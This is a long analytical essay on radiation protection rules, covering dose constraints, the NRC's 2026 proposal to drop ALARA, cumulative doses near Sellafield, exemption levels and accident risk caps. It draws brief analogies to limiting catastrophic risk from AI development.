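The case against the proposal depends on the ICRP's view that a dose just under the limit is acceptable only once the operator has optimised protection. The NRC argues instead that keeping doses below the public limit adequately protects health, and that reducing them further only provides a margin against exceeding it. Yet the NRC itself cites the conclusion of one analysis that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the yearly US limit for workers. Even someone who believes in a threshold should therefore expect a worker who receives 40 mSv in a year to face some added risk. The NRC also acknowledges that ALARA has generally led to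 low doses.

In reply, the NRC points out that its graded approach still weighs costs against doses, and argues that this satisfies the international requirement to optimise. Operators could reject a protective measure for workers if it cost more than the official price per unit of dose. How far they would have to adopt cheaper measures depends largely on guidance the NRC plans to issue after the rule. McDermott reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks companies designing small new ones could move faster. The NRC estimates that the rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, not counting benefits it could not quantify. That is a modest sum for a rule whose stated aim is to remove serious obstacles to nuclear power.

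The proposal would also raise the American constraint on the dose that a member of the public may receive from a facility's radioactive air emissions, from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The design objectives for reactor effluents, the liquids and gases that a plant releases in normal operation, would be revised to match. The NRC calculates that 70 years at the new level would carry a 0.09% risk of fatal cancer, compared with about 0.04% at the old one. It considers both risks small, since 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied air emissions from 412 facilities for its own rules, it found that none gave anyone more than 0.1 mSv a year, and most gave less than 0.01 mSv. Operators could evidently meet the stricter constraint, at least at the time of those studies.

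A plant whose effluents caused a dose of 0.25 mSv would have to report each year and consider measures to reduce them. If no measure was worth its cost, the operator could propose a higher constraint, as long as it stayed below the public dose limit. This nearly reverses the ICRP's 1990 argument that constraints should stop cost-benefit analysis from placing too much of the dose on a few people. Here, a cost-benefit analysis could justify raising the constraint for those same people. The ICRP does let a regulator reconsider a badly chosen constraint, but its stated reason for having constraints is to treat individuals fairly.

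The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026, and the public had until 31 August to comment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC proposes removing ALARA from radiation protection rules* (2026). In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months. On 22 October it announced its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, but *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that this rule concerns the use of test data from government demonstration reactors. The removal of ALARA was still a proposal then.

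## Whether bounds on single sources keep the total under the limit

Operators can all comply with their dose constraints and still, between them, give someone more than the dose limit. If N sources each give the same person a dose equal to the constraint c, then

total dose = N × c

If each source is constrained to 0.3 mSv a year, three sources can expose a person to at most 0.9 mSv, which is within the public limit of 1 mSv. A fourth could raise the total to 1.2 mSv, which is over the limit.

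A regulator could keep the total dose under the limit by dividing the limit by the number of sources. With a limit of 1 mSv and 25 sources, each constraint would be 0.04 mSv. The ICRP does not recommend this approach. The regulator would have to tighten every constraint whenever a new plant opened, and most of the tightening would achieve little, because hardly anyone is exposed to 25 plants. Even the sum of the constraints is not a firm ceiling on the total dose, since an operator can exceed its constraint without breaking a rule.

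### The ICRP's answer

The ICRP acknowledges that bounds on single sources might not protect people enough where there are several sources. It argues that as long as a person's doses are well below the thresholds for tissue damage, the harm from one source does not depend on the doses from the others, so a regulator can usually assess each source separately. It also "presumes that there will generally be a dominant source", in which case a well-chosen constraint on that source gives adequate protection.

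Under the linear no-threshold model, the harm from one source does not depend on the dose a person has received from others. This would nearly hold even if the true curve bent upwards somewhat. Suppose the risk per unit of dose rose steadily and was twice as high at 1 sievert as at very low doses. A source that gave 0.3 mSv to someone who had already received 3 mSv would then do only about 0.6% more harm than it would with no earlier dose. A threshold below which radiation did no harm would be a more serious problem for this independence.

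But independence does not keep the total down. It means that the fourth source in the example above adds as much risk as the first. A regulator can use it to work out what each source adds, but the dose limit concerns how much a person should have to tolerate in total. The ICRP's answer therefore depends on one source being dominant.

How dominant the source has to be depends on the constraint. Let f be the largest source's share of a person's total dose. If that source keeps to its constraint, then

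total dose ≤ c / f

With a constraint of 0.3 mSv per source, a person's total dose stays within 1 mSv as long as the largest source contributes at least 30% of it. For example, someone who receives 0.3 mSv from a power station and 0.2 mSv from each of three other plants receives 0.9 mSv in total, a third of it from the power station. This condition is fairly weak and probably holds for most people who live near a nuclear site.

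The higher the constraint on one source, the less dose other sources can add before the total exceeds the limit. A consultation draft, the ICRP's *2005 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, allowed constraints of up to 1 mSv a year for the public, the same as the dose limit. A source that reached such a constraint would leave no room for any other. The draft described its constraint values as maximums for "single dominant sources". The 2007 recommendations use the same phrase for their own table of constraints, but they require every constraint to be lower than the limit. The ICRP chose its values on the assumption that one source dominates, and it gives no data alongside that assumption on how often this is true.

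### The total dose near Sellafield

The British government's food and environment agencies check the total each year, independently of the companies that discharge the waste. In 2024 they carried out about 10,000 analyses and dose-rate measurements. They also survey what people near nuclear sites eat and where they spend their time. For each site, the representative person has the combination of habits that leads to the highest total dose from all human-made sources in the area.

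The most complicated case is the coast of Cumbria, in north-west England. Its radiation sources include the Sellafield nuclear site, a repository for low-level radioactive waste, and the remains of a phosphate plant near Whitehaven that discharged waste containing natural uranium and thorium into the sea. The representative person there eats a lot of crustaceans and other seafood. The *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024* (2025) gives this person's dose as follows.

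| Source | Dose in 2023 (mSv) | Dose in 2024 (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Past discharges from the phosphate plant | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Sellafield and the waste repository | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Total | 0.23 | 0.20 |

One source, the phosphate plant, accounts for about 90% of this person's dose. The plant closed in 1992, so no constraint on an operator can now reduce that part of the dose. A regulator who looked only at discharges from the Sellafield nuclear site would have seen less than a tenth of the total.

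The 0.18 mSv estimate is also uncertain, because most of the dose comes from polonium-210, which seafood contains naturally. The agencies estimate the plant's contribution by subtracting a typical natural concentration from the one they measure. The concentrations in crustaceans in 2024 were within or close to the natural range, so a modest change in the assumed natural level could change the estimate a lot. The total fell between 2023 and 2024 mostly because polonium concentrations in lobsters were lower.

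Sellafield Ltd, the site's operator, estimates in its *Environmental Performance Review 2025 26* (2026) that past and current activities at Sellafield give a dose of 0.044 mSv, more than twice what the regulators attributed to the site for 2024. The company explains that the regulators' assessment covers all sources, and that most of the radioactivity from these sources does not come from Sellafield. The person with the highest total dose may not be the one who receives the most from Sellafield. Adding up each operator's estimate for its own most exposed neighbour could therefore give a total higher than any real person's dose. The N × c calculation also errs on the high side, because it assumes that every source exposes the same person as heavily as possible.

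Assessments of single sources can differ from the totals for other reasons too. At Trawsfynydd, a Welsh nuclear power station that is being dismantled, the agencies estimated a total dose of 0.010 mSv for the representative person in 2024. Their separate assessment of the site's own contribution gave a higher figure, 0.037 mSv for one-year-old infants. Adding up figures from assessments with different purposes therefore doesn't give a reliable total.

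The highest total at any British nuclear site in 2024 was 0.22 mSv, at Capenhurst in north-west England. Most of it was radiation directly from the site, and the total rose from 0.15 mSv the year before because the estimate of that radiation was higher. The total was 0.021 mSv or less at 21 of the 25 locations on the agencies' list. A hypothetical person who received the highest dose at all 25 locations in the same year would get about 0.78 mSv, still below the limit. If each location instead gave that person 0.3 mSv, the total would be 7.5 mSv.

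So British totals are well below the limit mainly because actual doses are far below the constraints and most sites are a long way apart. The agencies have since published their figures for 2025. The series' web page, the Environment Agency's *Radioactivity in food and the environment (RIFE) report* (2018, updated October 2026), describes public exposure near the sites as low and within dose limits.

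### What counts as one source

The number of sources in the calculation depends on what counts as one source. The ICRP's definition covers any object or activity that gives people a dose that could in principle be measured or calculated. A source may be an X-ray machine, a whole hospital or a type of procedure, such as nuclear medicine. It may also be a whole installation that releases radioactive material. Once the material has dispersed, the source may be the part of it that people are exposed to, so the residue off Whitehaven can count as a source even though the plant is gone.

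The ICRP generally links the definition of a source to the choice of protective measures. This is sensible, since there is little point in treating two machines separately if one manager controls both and the same wall would shield them. But it leaves room for manipulation. Suppose two reactors on one site each give a neighbour 0.25 mSv a year, and the constraint is 0.3 mSv a year per source. The neighbour's total dose of 0.5 mSv exceeds the constraint if the site counts as one source, but both reactors comply if they count separately.

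A regulator can distort the result in the other direction by grouping unrelated sources. Suppose a power station gives a neighbour 0.29 mSv and an unrelated laboratory gives the same neighbour 0.02 mSv. Together they exceed 0.3 mSv, so a regulator who grouped them could demand expensive measures from a laboratory that contributes very little.

The ICRP warns against both practices but provides no test for recognising them. It expects the regulator and the operator to reach a practical agreement if both follow the spirit of its policies. That may be enough when they trust each other. But an operator that wants to avoid the cost of protection has a reason to split its sources, and an AI developer could gain in the same way by counting each deployment separately. The British bound of 0.5 mSv a year for a whole site removes part of the incentive, because splitting a source within the site does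 not raise the total allowance. The bound doesn't help when two companies operate neighbouring sites.

A similar difficulty arises with workers. A constraint for a maintenance job might cover the reactor under repair but not the waste store next door, even though the same crew may receive doses from both. The ICRP therefore asks the designer to specify which sources a constraint covers.

### Doses that build up over time

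Doses from even a single source can also add up across years, because long-lived material builds up in the environment. Regulators can account for this by using the dose commitment, which the ICRP describes as the total dose that would eventually result from an event such as one year of discharges.

Suppose one year's discharge gives a neighbour a dose of d₀ in the same year, d₁ in the next year, d₂ in the year after, and so on. The dose commitment from that year's discharge is

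dose commitment = d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + …

If the plant discharges the same amount every year, then in its third year the neighbour receives d₀ from the current discharge, d₁ from last year's and d₂ from the first year's. Each further year of operation adds another term, so the neighbour's yearly dose rises towards the dose commitment but never exceeds it. If a regulator checks that the commitment from one year's discharge is below the bound, the yearly dose will stay below the bound in every future year, as long as discharges and people's habits stay the same.

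For example, suppose the dose from one year's discharge is 0.02 mSv at first and then falls by 10% a year. The commitment is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 mSv. The neighbour's yearly dose reaches 0.13 mSv in the plant's tenth year and approaches 0.2 mSv after several decades. A constraint of 0.3 mSv therefore leaves room for only one such plant in the long run, although comparing it with the first year's 0.02 mSv alone would suggest room for 15.

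If the plant will close after ten years, the full commitment overstates the highest yearly dose, and the regulator can stop the sum at the tenth term. But exposure continues after a plant closes. The Whitehaven plant had been shut for more than 30 years when its past discharges gave the representative person 0.18 mSv. The polonium-210 it released has long since decayed, since its half-life is less than five months, but much longer-lived radionuclides from the plant's discharges keep producing more.

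The ICRP's stricter constraint for long-lived material, about 0.1 mSv a year, would not have covered the Cumbrian coast case. It applies to artificial radionuclides, and the largest part of the dose there came from natural radioactive material that an industrial plant had released into the sea. The ICRP considers the constraint neither feasible nor necessary for natural material, even in planned situations.

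### A quarter of the limit in the United States

American rules often use a figure of 0.25 mSv a year, a quarter of the public limit. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a scientific body that advises on American radiation standards, explained the reasoning in its 1993 recommendations. If a single site could give someone more than a quarter of the limit, its operator should make sure that person's total from all human-made sources, apart from medical care, stays within 1 mSv. An operator that does not assess this total should keep the dose from everything under its control to 0.25 mSv.

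The figure thus serves partly as a trigger for finding out about other sources. Above it, the operator has to add in the doses from those sources. Below it, the operator can ignore them, on the assumption that nobody will be heavily exposed to more than four sites. By the formula above, the total dose then stays within the limit as long as the largest source contributes at least 25% of that total. This is more careful than presuming that one source dominates, but it requires the operator to obtain information about other companies' sites.

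The NRC's 2026 proposal would raise the constraint on air emissions to 0.25 mSv, which the proposal describes as keeping an "ample margin with the public dose limit" of 1 mSv. That margin is 0.75 mSv for a person who lives near one plant, but it falls to zero for someone near four plants that all use their full allowance. The proposal would also allow plants to apply for a higher constraint. If one plant were granted 0.8 mSv, a person who received that full dose and another 0.25 mSv from a neighbouring plant would exceed the limit.

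The Environmental Protection Agency had already taken a different approach in 1977, in 40 CFR Part 190. This standard also sets a limit of 0.25 mSv a year, measured as dose to the whole body, but the limit covers planned discharges and direct radiation from the whole uranium fuel cycle. The cycle includes milling and enriching uranium, making fuel, running power stations and reprocessing used fuel. The same 0.25 mSv limit therefore protects someone who lives near both a power station and a fuel factory and someone who lives near only one of them, and an owner can't get a higher limit by splitting a plant in two. However, when the combined dose is too high, regulators have to decide which operator must reduce its share.

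### Gases that spread worldwide

No single source dominates people's exposure when a pollutant spreads around the world. Krypton-85 is a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes mainly when a plant reprocesses the fuel. It hardly reacts with anything and has a half-life of almost 11 years, so it lasts long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. Each release gives a tiny dose to almost everyone on Earth.

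Suppose there were 1,000 plants and each gave every person in the world 0.001 mSv a year from such a gas. Each plant's contribution would be 300 times smaller than a constraint of 0.3 mSv, yet everyone would receive 1 mSv, the whole of the public limit. The largest source's share would be 0.1%, so the formula above would guarantee only that the total was below 300 mSv. Dose constraints would be practically useless here, and distance would not help either. (AI catastrophe resembles this case more than it resembles a local discharge, since the risks from all developers fall on the same people.)

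40 CFR Part 190 limits releases in proportion to the electricity that the nuclear fuel cycle produces. The limits are in curies per gigawatt-year. A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second, and a gigawatt-year is the output of a large reactor running at full power for a year.

| Material | Maximum release per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 50,000 curies |
| Iodine-129 | 0.005 curies |
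| Plutonium-239 and other long-lived alpha emitters heavier than uranium | 0.0005 curies |

The allowance for krypton is ten million times the one for iodine. People breathe most krypton back out, but iodine collects in the thyroid. Iodine-129 also has a half-life of about 16 million years, so any that escapes is effectively permanent.

Unlike a constraint for each plant, these caps don't depend on how anyone counts sources. If a company replaces one reprocessing plant with two that each handle half the fuel, the combined allowance stays the same. But the caps don't limit the size of the industry, so the permitted release grows with the electricity generated. An industry that generates 100 gigawatt-years of electricity a year is allowed to release up to 5 million curies of krypton-85 annually. The NRC cites a US policy goal of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to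 400 gigawatts by 2050. If the reactors ran at full power all year, the permitted annual release would rise to 20 million curies under the same rule. Actual releases would depend on how much fuel was reprocessed and how much of the krypton the plants captured.

Build-up also matters here, because krypton-85 has a half-life of almost 11 years. It accumulates until the atmosphere holds roughly 15 years' worth of releases, when decay balances each year's addition. The total would then be nearly 80 million curies if 5 million were released each year, and about 310 million if 20 million were. Iodine-129 would not reach such a balance on any timescale that matters to a regulator.

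In the 1970s, radiation protection authorities in the Nordic countries proposed capping the collective dose per unit of electricity instead of the quantity of each material. The collective dose would include what people receive in later years, so it is a dose commitment summed over everyone exposed. This puts krypton, iodine and all other releases on one scale, which the American caps do not. It also allows a calculation of the average dose that a given amount of nuclear power would eventually cause:

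average yearly dose = collective dose per gigawatt-year × gigawatt-years generated per person each year

Suppose the cap were 10 person-sieverts per gigawatt-year, and 10 billion people each used an average of 1 kilowatt of nuclear electricity. The world would generate 10,000 gigawatt-years annually, and the collective dose would be 100,000 person-sieverts, or 0.01 mSv for each person. If everyone used ten times as much electricity, the average would be 0.1 mSv. To choose the cap, regulators would have to estimate how large the industry might become and decide what average dose future people should accept. They would have to revise the cap if the industry outgrew their estimate.

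The ICRP has since become wary of this kind of calculation. In its 2007 recommendations, it said that total collective dose is not a useful tool for decisions when the exposures extend over large populations, large areas or long periods. The total can mislead because it combines very different exposures, and because estimates of both the doses and the number of people exposed become less certain further into the future. The ICRP suggests that decision-makers could give less weight to very low doses and to doses in the distant future, as long as they are open about how they do so.

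The concern about uncertainty is reasonable, particularly for iodine-129, because most of its calculated dose might fall on people living thousands of years from now. But giving less weight to very low doses can hide the problem that the caps were meant to solve. In the example of the 1,000 plants, each contribution is very low, so a regulator who disregarded very low doses would disregard the entire 1 mSv.

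## Doses considered too small to regulate

Regulators disregard some very low doses because almost every material is slightly radioactive, including the human body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) excludes exposures from regulation if nobody can realistically control them, such as the dose from natural potassium in the body. It also lets regulators exempt sources that they could control but that carry too little risk to be worth regulating, such as smoke detectors containing a tiny amount of radioactive material.

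The usual exemption level is about 10 microsieverts (0.01 mSv) a year from each source, or 1% of the public dose limit. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, a year's dose at this level carries a risk of 1 in 2 million.

### The derivation of the exemption level

Countries needed a common rule because consumer products cross borders. The IAEA's *Principles for the Exemption of Radiation Sources and Practices from Regulatory Control* (1988) was the first international consensus on the subject. Experts from the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency worked on the text in Vienna that March. Cunningham (1988), an NRC official, circulated their draft in *International Guidance on the De Minimis Issue*. The draft shows how the experts arrived at the figure.

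They began with the dose that an individual could regard as trivial. Few people would spend their own money to reduce a very small yearly risk of death, and most writers on the subject had put the level of no concern between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. The experts converted this into a dose:

trivial dose = trivial yearly risk / risk per sievert

At the risk estimate of the time, 1% per sievert, a trivial dose came to between 10 and 100 microsieverts a year. The experts then compared this with natural background radiation, which they put at about 2,000 microsieverts a year. People ignore how background radiation varies from place to place when they move house or go on holiday, so a dose of one to a few percent of it, or 20 to 100 microsieverts, also seemed trivial. The experts settled on "some tens" of microsieverts a year. They admitted that few people have an intuitive sense of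 such small risks, and that any figure would leave some feeling inadequately protected.

This trivial dose was the total for one person from all exempt sources. Because a person may encounter several of them, the experts suggested limiting each source to part of that total, about 10 microsieverts.

The experts also added a test on collective dose. A formal study to optimise protection would cost at least several thousand dollars, and the IAEA then valued a person-sievert in the thousands of dollars too. If a practice caused only a few person-sieverts in total, the study would cost more than the value of the harm it could prevent. For a continuing practice, the experts converted this into a threshold of about 1 person-sievert per year of operation. They thought that leaving the harm below that level unregulated was already the optimal choice, though they still regarded it as a concern.

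Both calculations would give different results today. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the same trivial risks correspond to 2 to 20 microsieverts a year, so one source giving 10 microsieverts a year would still count as trivial, but three together would not. At the NRC's current price of $520,000 per person-sievert, a $50,000 study of a practice that caused a tenth of a person-sievert could be worthwhile if it showed how to avoid the dose.

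### How many exempt sources it takes

If each exempt source gives the same person 10 microsieverts (0.01 mSv) a year, 30 sources add up to 0.3 mSv, the usual constraint for a single source, and 100 add up to the public limit of 1 mSv. Reaching the limit this way is unlikely, because 10 microsieverts is the average dose in the group that a source exposes most, and a person would have to belong to that group for 100 different sources.

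The trivial dose itself is much easier to exceed. If it is 30 microsieverts, a fourth source is enough. The derivation allows for accumulation by assuming that people are exposed to only a few exempt sources, but nobody adds up the doses to check. A volume from the US National Academies gives this assumption some support, arguing that one or two routes of exposure usually dominate, so the total is unlikely to be more than several times the largest contribution. But that argument is about a single hazardous material reaching someone through air, water and food, so it is less reassuring about unrelated products.

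The draft that Cunningham circulated included some safeguards. Operators may not dilute material or split up a practice to get below the exemption level, and regulators should treat neighbouring landfills that expose the same people as one practice. The experts also wanted regulators to reconsider exemptions periodically, partly by buying radioactive products in shops and testing them. (An exemption level for AI would need a stricter allowance, since the risks all fall on the same people.)

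### The "Below Regulatory Concern" policy

The United States tried to set more lenient levels. In 1985 Congress told the NRC to create a procedure for exempting waste with very little radioactivity. The NRC's "Below Regulatory Concern" policy (Federal Register, 1990) also covered consumer products, recycled materials and the release of cleaned-up sites.

| Criterion | International guidance, 1988 | NRC policy, 1990 |
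|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to the most exposed group from one practice | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv, or 0.01 mSv for widely distributed products |
| Collective dose from one practice in a year | 1 person-sievert | 10 person-sieverts |

The NRC assumed that doses below these levels still carried some risk. Under the linear no-threshold model it used, 0.1 mSv a year for 70 years carries a 3.5 in 10,000 risk of fatal cancer. It argued that people accept differences in dose without thinking about them, such as the extra 0.6 to 0.7 mSv a year from living in Denver instead of Washington, or the 0.05 mSv from a return flight across the country.

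According to a chronology in the NRC's files, its staff experts had agreed on 0.01 mSv in June 1988, but a senior official told them a month later to raise the figure. At 0.1 mSv each, ten exempt practices could give one person the whole public dose limit. The NRC's chairman, Kenneth Carr, acknowledged this but thought it highly improbable, because the NRC would watch for practices that exposed the same people. He also admitted that the NRC did not know how many exemptions people would request. The stricter figure for widely distributed products was meant to deal with this uncertainty, but it was only interim. Commissioner James Curtiss wanted to make it permanent.

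Curtiss also objected to the collective criterion. A practice at 10 person-sieverts causes an expected 0.5 deaths for each year of operation (10 × 5%), and the NRC took comfort that this was less than one. But Curtiss pointed out that fifteen such practices would cause between five and ten deaths. If the deaths are independent, the chance of causing none in a given year is about 61% for one practice and less than 1 in 1,000 for fifteen together.

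Carr replied that the public already accepted exempt products with collective doses of this size. Smoke detectors caused 8 person-sieverts a year, watches with luminous tritium paint caused 12, and thorium lantern mantles caused 86. These figures show that the new criterion was consistent with earlier decisions, but not that those decisions were right. Few buyers of lantern mantles can have known the collective dose from them. The effluents of all American power reactors caused about 1.1 person-sieverts in 1986.

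The NRC also let analysts exclude individual doses below 0.001 mSv a year from the collective dose. If a product gave each of 250 million Americans slightly less than that, its collective dose would count as zero under the policy. The true collective dose would be nearly 250 person-sieverts a year, 25 times the criterion, and the linear model would predict about 12 deaths for each year of use.

The NRC intended to make states follow its exemptions, including those for waste. Some states wanted to set their own standards, and Curtiss thought it incongruous for the NRC to call a risk too small for its concern while dictating how states handled it. In a letter to a House committee, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) commented on two bills that would have let states regulate the exempted waste. The NRC suspended the policy indefinitely in 1991, and Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy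 Act of 1992. The NRC formally withdrew the policy in August 1993 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Withdraws Below Regulatory Concern Policy Statements*, 1993).

### Clarke's "controllable dose"

In 1999, as ICRP chairman, Clarke proposed a simpler system. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), he wanted to remedy the "apparent incoherence" of the existing one. His system would set a single maximum for the controllable dose, meaning the dose to one person from any source that somebody can reasonably control. Only uncontrolled accidents and life-saving medical procedures would give anyone much more than this maximum. He labelled a dose of a few tens of microsieverts, at the bottom of his scale, a trivial risk.

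Clarke's treatment of large populations was controversial. Under his principle, a source that poses only a trivial risk to the person it exposes most needs no further control, however many other people it exposes, so regulators would not need collective dose to decide whether the source was acceptable. The proposal is appealing because a regulator could truthfully tell each person that their risk is negligible, and nobody would have much of a complaint on their own behalf.

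The Health Physics Society, the American professional body for radiation protection, responded in *Controllable Dose* (2000). It agreed that protection should be based on the individual and opposed using collective dose to set standards. But it considered Clarke's trivial level too low to include in the system, and wanted the lowest level for triggering an investigation set at 1 mSv a year, a hundred times the exemption level. It also rejected numerical risk estimates for doses below 50 mSv in a year or 100 mSv in a lifetime.

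### Whether many tiny risks add up to a serious harm

*Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* (Sumner and Gilmour, 1995) had already argued against this reasoning, using krypton-85 from Sellafield as its example. If the site discharged as much as its draft permit allowed, one year's krypton would give people worldwide an average dose of 27 billionths of a sievert, about 1/370 of the exemption level. Over 4.5 billion people, this would add up to 123 person-sieverts, or about six deaths.

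They compared the krypton discharge to a gunman who has vowed to kill one Londoner at random. Each Londoner's risk is one in several million, but the police should obviously stop him. The comparison is effective against the claim that a risk to each person is acceptable just because it is tiny. It is less useful for deciding what to do about the discharge, because the gunman intends to kill, and stopping him does not use up money that could save more lives elsewhere.

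Sumner and Gilmour discussed a critic's complaint that an effluent treatment plant at Sellafield cost £500 million to prevent two theoretical deaths a year, and that the money could have done more good elsewhere. They answered that nobody would actually have spent the savings that way. They may well be right, but the critic's calculation is still worth making. If the plant ran for 30 years, it would cost about £8 million per death avoided, before running costs. Adding up tiny doses lets a regulator find out whether reducing them is worth the cost, without obliging it to eliminate them.

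The philosopher Per Wikman-Svahn examined the idea of ignoring trivial risks in *Trivial risks and the new radiation protection system* (2004). Many small risks can combine into a large one for a single person, as the hundred exempt sources would. Small risks spread over many people can produce a large expected number of deaths and make it very likely that several people are harmed, even if nobody's own risk is noticeable. He would allow regulators to ignore small doses only case by case, and only if the expected harm stays small. This is close to the 1988 guidance, which combined an individual dose level with a test on collective dose, whereas Clarke's principle would keep only the individual level.

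Another argument for ignoring small doses is that nobody can detect the harm. Hansson (2000) replied with an example in *Seven Myths of Risk*. Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that causes a rare liver cancer in 0.5% of them. Almost nobody gets this cancer otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. Another chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It also causes five cancers, but the number of lung cancers in a group that size typically varies by nine or ten through chance alone, so a study would probably miss the five extra cases.

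Hansson aimed this argument at the Health Physics Society's refusal to estimate risks at low doses. The society's cut-off is a lifetime dose of 100 mSv, which under the linear model adds a 0.5% risk of fatal cancer, the same as in his example. The society could reply that the model may be wrong at such doses, but whether the deaths happen at all is a separate question, and our inability to count them does not settle it. In *Radiation protection* (2011), Hansson also rejected as fallacious another writer's appeal to background radiation. The 1988 experts and the NRC both relied on comparisons with background. Such comparisons may show what people tolerate, but an unavoidable natural dose does not justify adding an avoidable one.

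Hansson defends collective dose, but in his 2000 talk he also criticised risk analysts for adding up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. He thinks each person has a right not to have others impose risks on them, though other considerations can sometimes override it. On this view, a company that discharges krypton owes each exposed person a justification, however small the dose. Showing that total benefits exceed total harms would not be enough.

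### The ICRP's middle position

The ICRP is wary of collective dose but still wants operators to use it when they compare technologies or ways of doing a job. However, it says that predicting cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations is unreasonable because the estimates are so uncertain. By this standard, Sumner and Gilmour should not have calculated six deaths from krypton.

The risk from very low doses is uncertain, but that does not mean they cause no deaths. A US National Research Council committee, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited in its 1990 policy, warned that the true risk could be higher or lower than the linear model predicts. A regulator deciding whether Sellafield should capture its krypton also needs some estimate of the benefit, even a poor one.

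The ICRP suggests giving less weight to very low doses but does not specify how much less, so the estimated benefit of avoiding them depends heavily on the weight a regulator chooses. At the NRC's dollar value for avoided dose, avoiding 123 person-sieverts is worth about $64 million for each year of discharges. That figure falls to $6.4 million if the regulator gives such low doses a tenth of their full weight, and to zero if it ignores them.

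## Accidents: limits on the probability of harm

The bounds above apply to doses from normal operation. A reactor may give its neighbours 0.01 mSv a year for decades and still have a small chance of giving them 100,000 times as much in one afternoon. Dose constraints do not bound that chance, because planners compare only expected doses with them. The ICRP has a separate bound for accidents. This is the part of the system closest to what a government would need for AI, since an AI catastrophe, like a reactor accident, may never happen.

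### The risk constraint

The ICRP uses the term potential exposure for a dose that might not occur. A planned activity might lead to an unplanned exposure like this through a mistake, an equipment failure, the loss of a radioactive source or a malicious act. Designers sometimes have to trade potential exposure against normal exposure. Storing long-lived waste instead of dispersing it reduces the doses from discharges but creates a stockpile that could leak. Inspecting the stockpile to keep it safe also adds to the inspectors' normal doses.

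To assess potential exposure, planners describe the sequences of events that could lead to a dose, then estimate how likely each sequence is and what dose it would give. For each sequence they can calculate

yearly risk of death = yearly probability of the accident × probability of death given the dose

The second factor includes deaths long after the accident, so a death from cancer 30 years later counts in full. If a source could have several kinds of accident, the planner adds up the results. The total should be below the risk constraint, which the ICRP sets at 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public and 2 in 10,000 a year for workers.

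The risk constraint for workers is based on doses from normal operations. Even where operators have optimised protection, the average worker in some types of job receives about 5 mSv a year. At a risk of 4% per sievert, that dose carries a 2 in 10,000 risk of fatal cancer (0.005 × 0.04), and the ICRP allows about the same risk from accidents. In principle, a source's risk constraint should match the health risk implied by its dose constraint. For the public, the two roughly match, since a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a dose of 0.2 mSv, a little below the usual dose constraint of 0.3 mSv.

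If only one accident is possible at a source, its highest allowed probability is the public risk constraint divided by the probability of death if the accident happens.

| Dose from the accident | Probability of death | Highest yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 0.5% | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 mSv (1 sievert) | 5% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 mSv | about 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Any dose certain to kill | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |

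The figure for 1 sievert is probably too lenient. The 5% coefficient includes the ICRP's halving of the cancer risk for low doses spread over time, which does not apply to a large dose received at once. Without the halving, the risk of death would be nearer 10%, and the limit on the accident's yearly probability would be about 1 in 10,000.

Regulators of large nuclear plants often simplify this procedure by choosing a few representative accidents and setting a maximum dose for each. The NRC's 2026 proposal, for example, would apply a criterion of 100 mSv to the accidents that a reactor must be designed to withstand. The ICRP advises regulators to derive such doses from the risk constraint and the probability of each accident.

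### No total for accidents

For normal doses, the ICRP's 2007 recommendations include both a constraint on each source and a limit on a person's total dose. For accidents, they include only a risk constraint, which they describe purely as a bound on one source. They give no number for the accident risk that a person may bear from all sources together.

If someone lives near five plants that each just meet the public risk constraint, their yearly risk of death from accidents is 5 in 100,000, the same as the risk from a year's dose at the public limit of 1 mSv. A sixth plant would take the risk above that level without breaching any ICRP limit or constraint. A regulator could easily convert the dose limit into a limit on total accident risk, but the ICRP has not recommended this.

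The radiation model lacks what matters most for AI, which is a limit on the combined probability of catastrophe. A government that copied the ICRP's accident rules would have to add one, either by adapting the dose limit's cap on total exposure or by drawing on the work of nuclear regulators, some of whom have tried to set broader limits.

### Britain's cap on a whole reactor programme

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed Britain's nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and a revised edition in 1992.

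Much of the document concerns the risk to one person. HSE took a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that any member of the public should tolerate from a large industrial plant, and adopted 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. But HSE recognised that a major accident could start at any reactor in the country, so the combined risk from all the plants mattered as well as the risk from each. The 1988 edition therefore proposed a cap on the combined risk from a hypothetical programme of modern reactors, under which one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable.

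This limit is a close precedent for a total cap on AI risk because it applies to the combined probability of a large event from many sources. If 20 reactors shared the total of 1 in 10,000 a year, the average share would be 1 in 200,000. With 50 reactors, it would be 1 in 500,000.

The 1992 edition compares nuclear accidents with other disasters that the country guards against. HSE had calculated that the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The specification for the Thames Barrier required the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred from these cases that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest chance of a major disaster that people would tolerate, and that they might reasonably demand a lower chance for nuclear power, which they could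 choose to do without.

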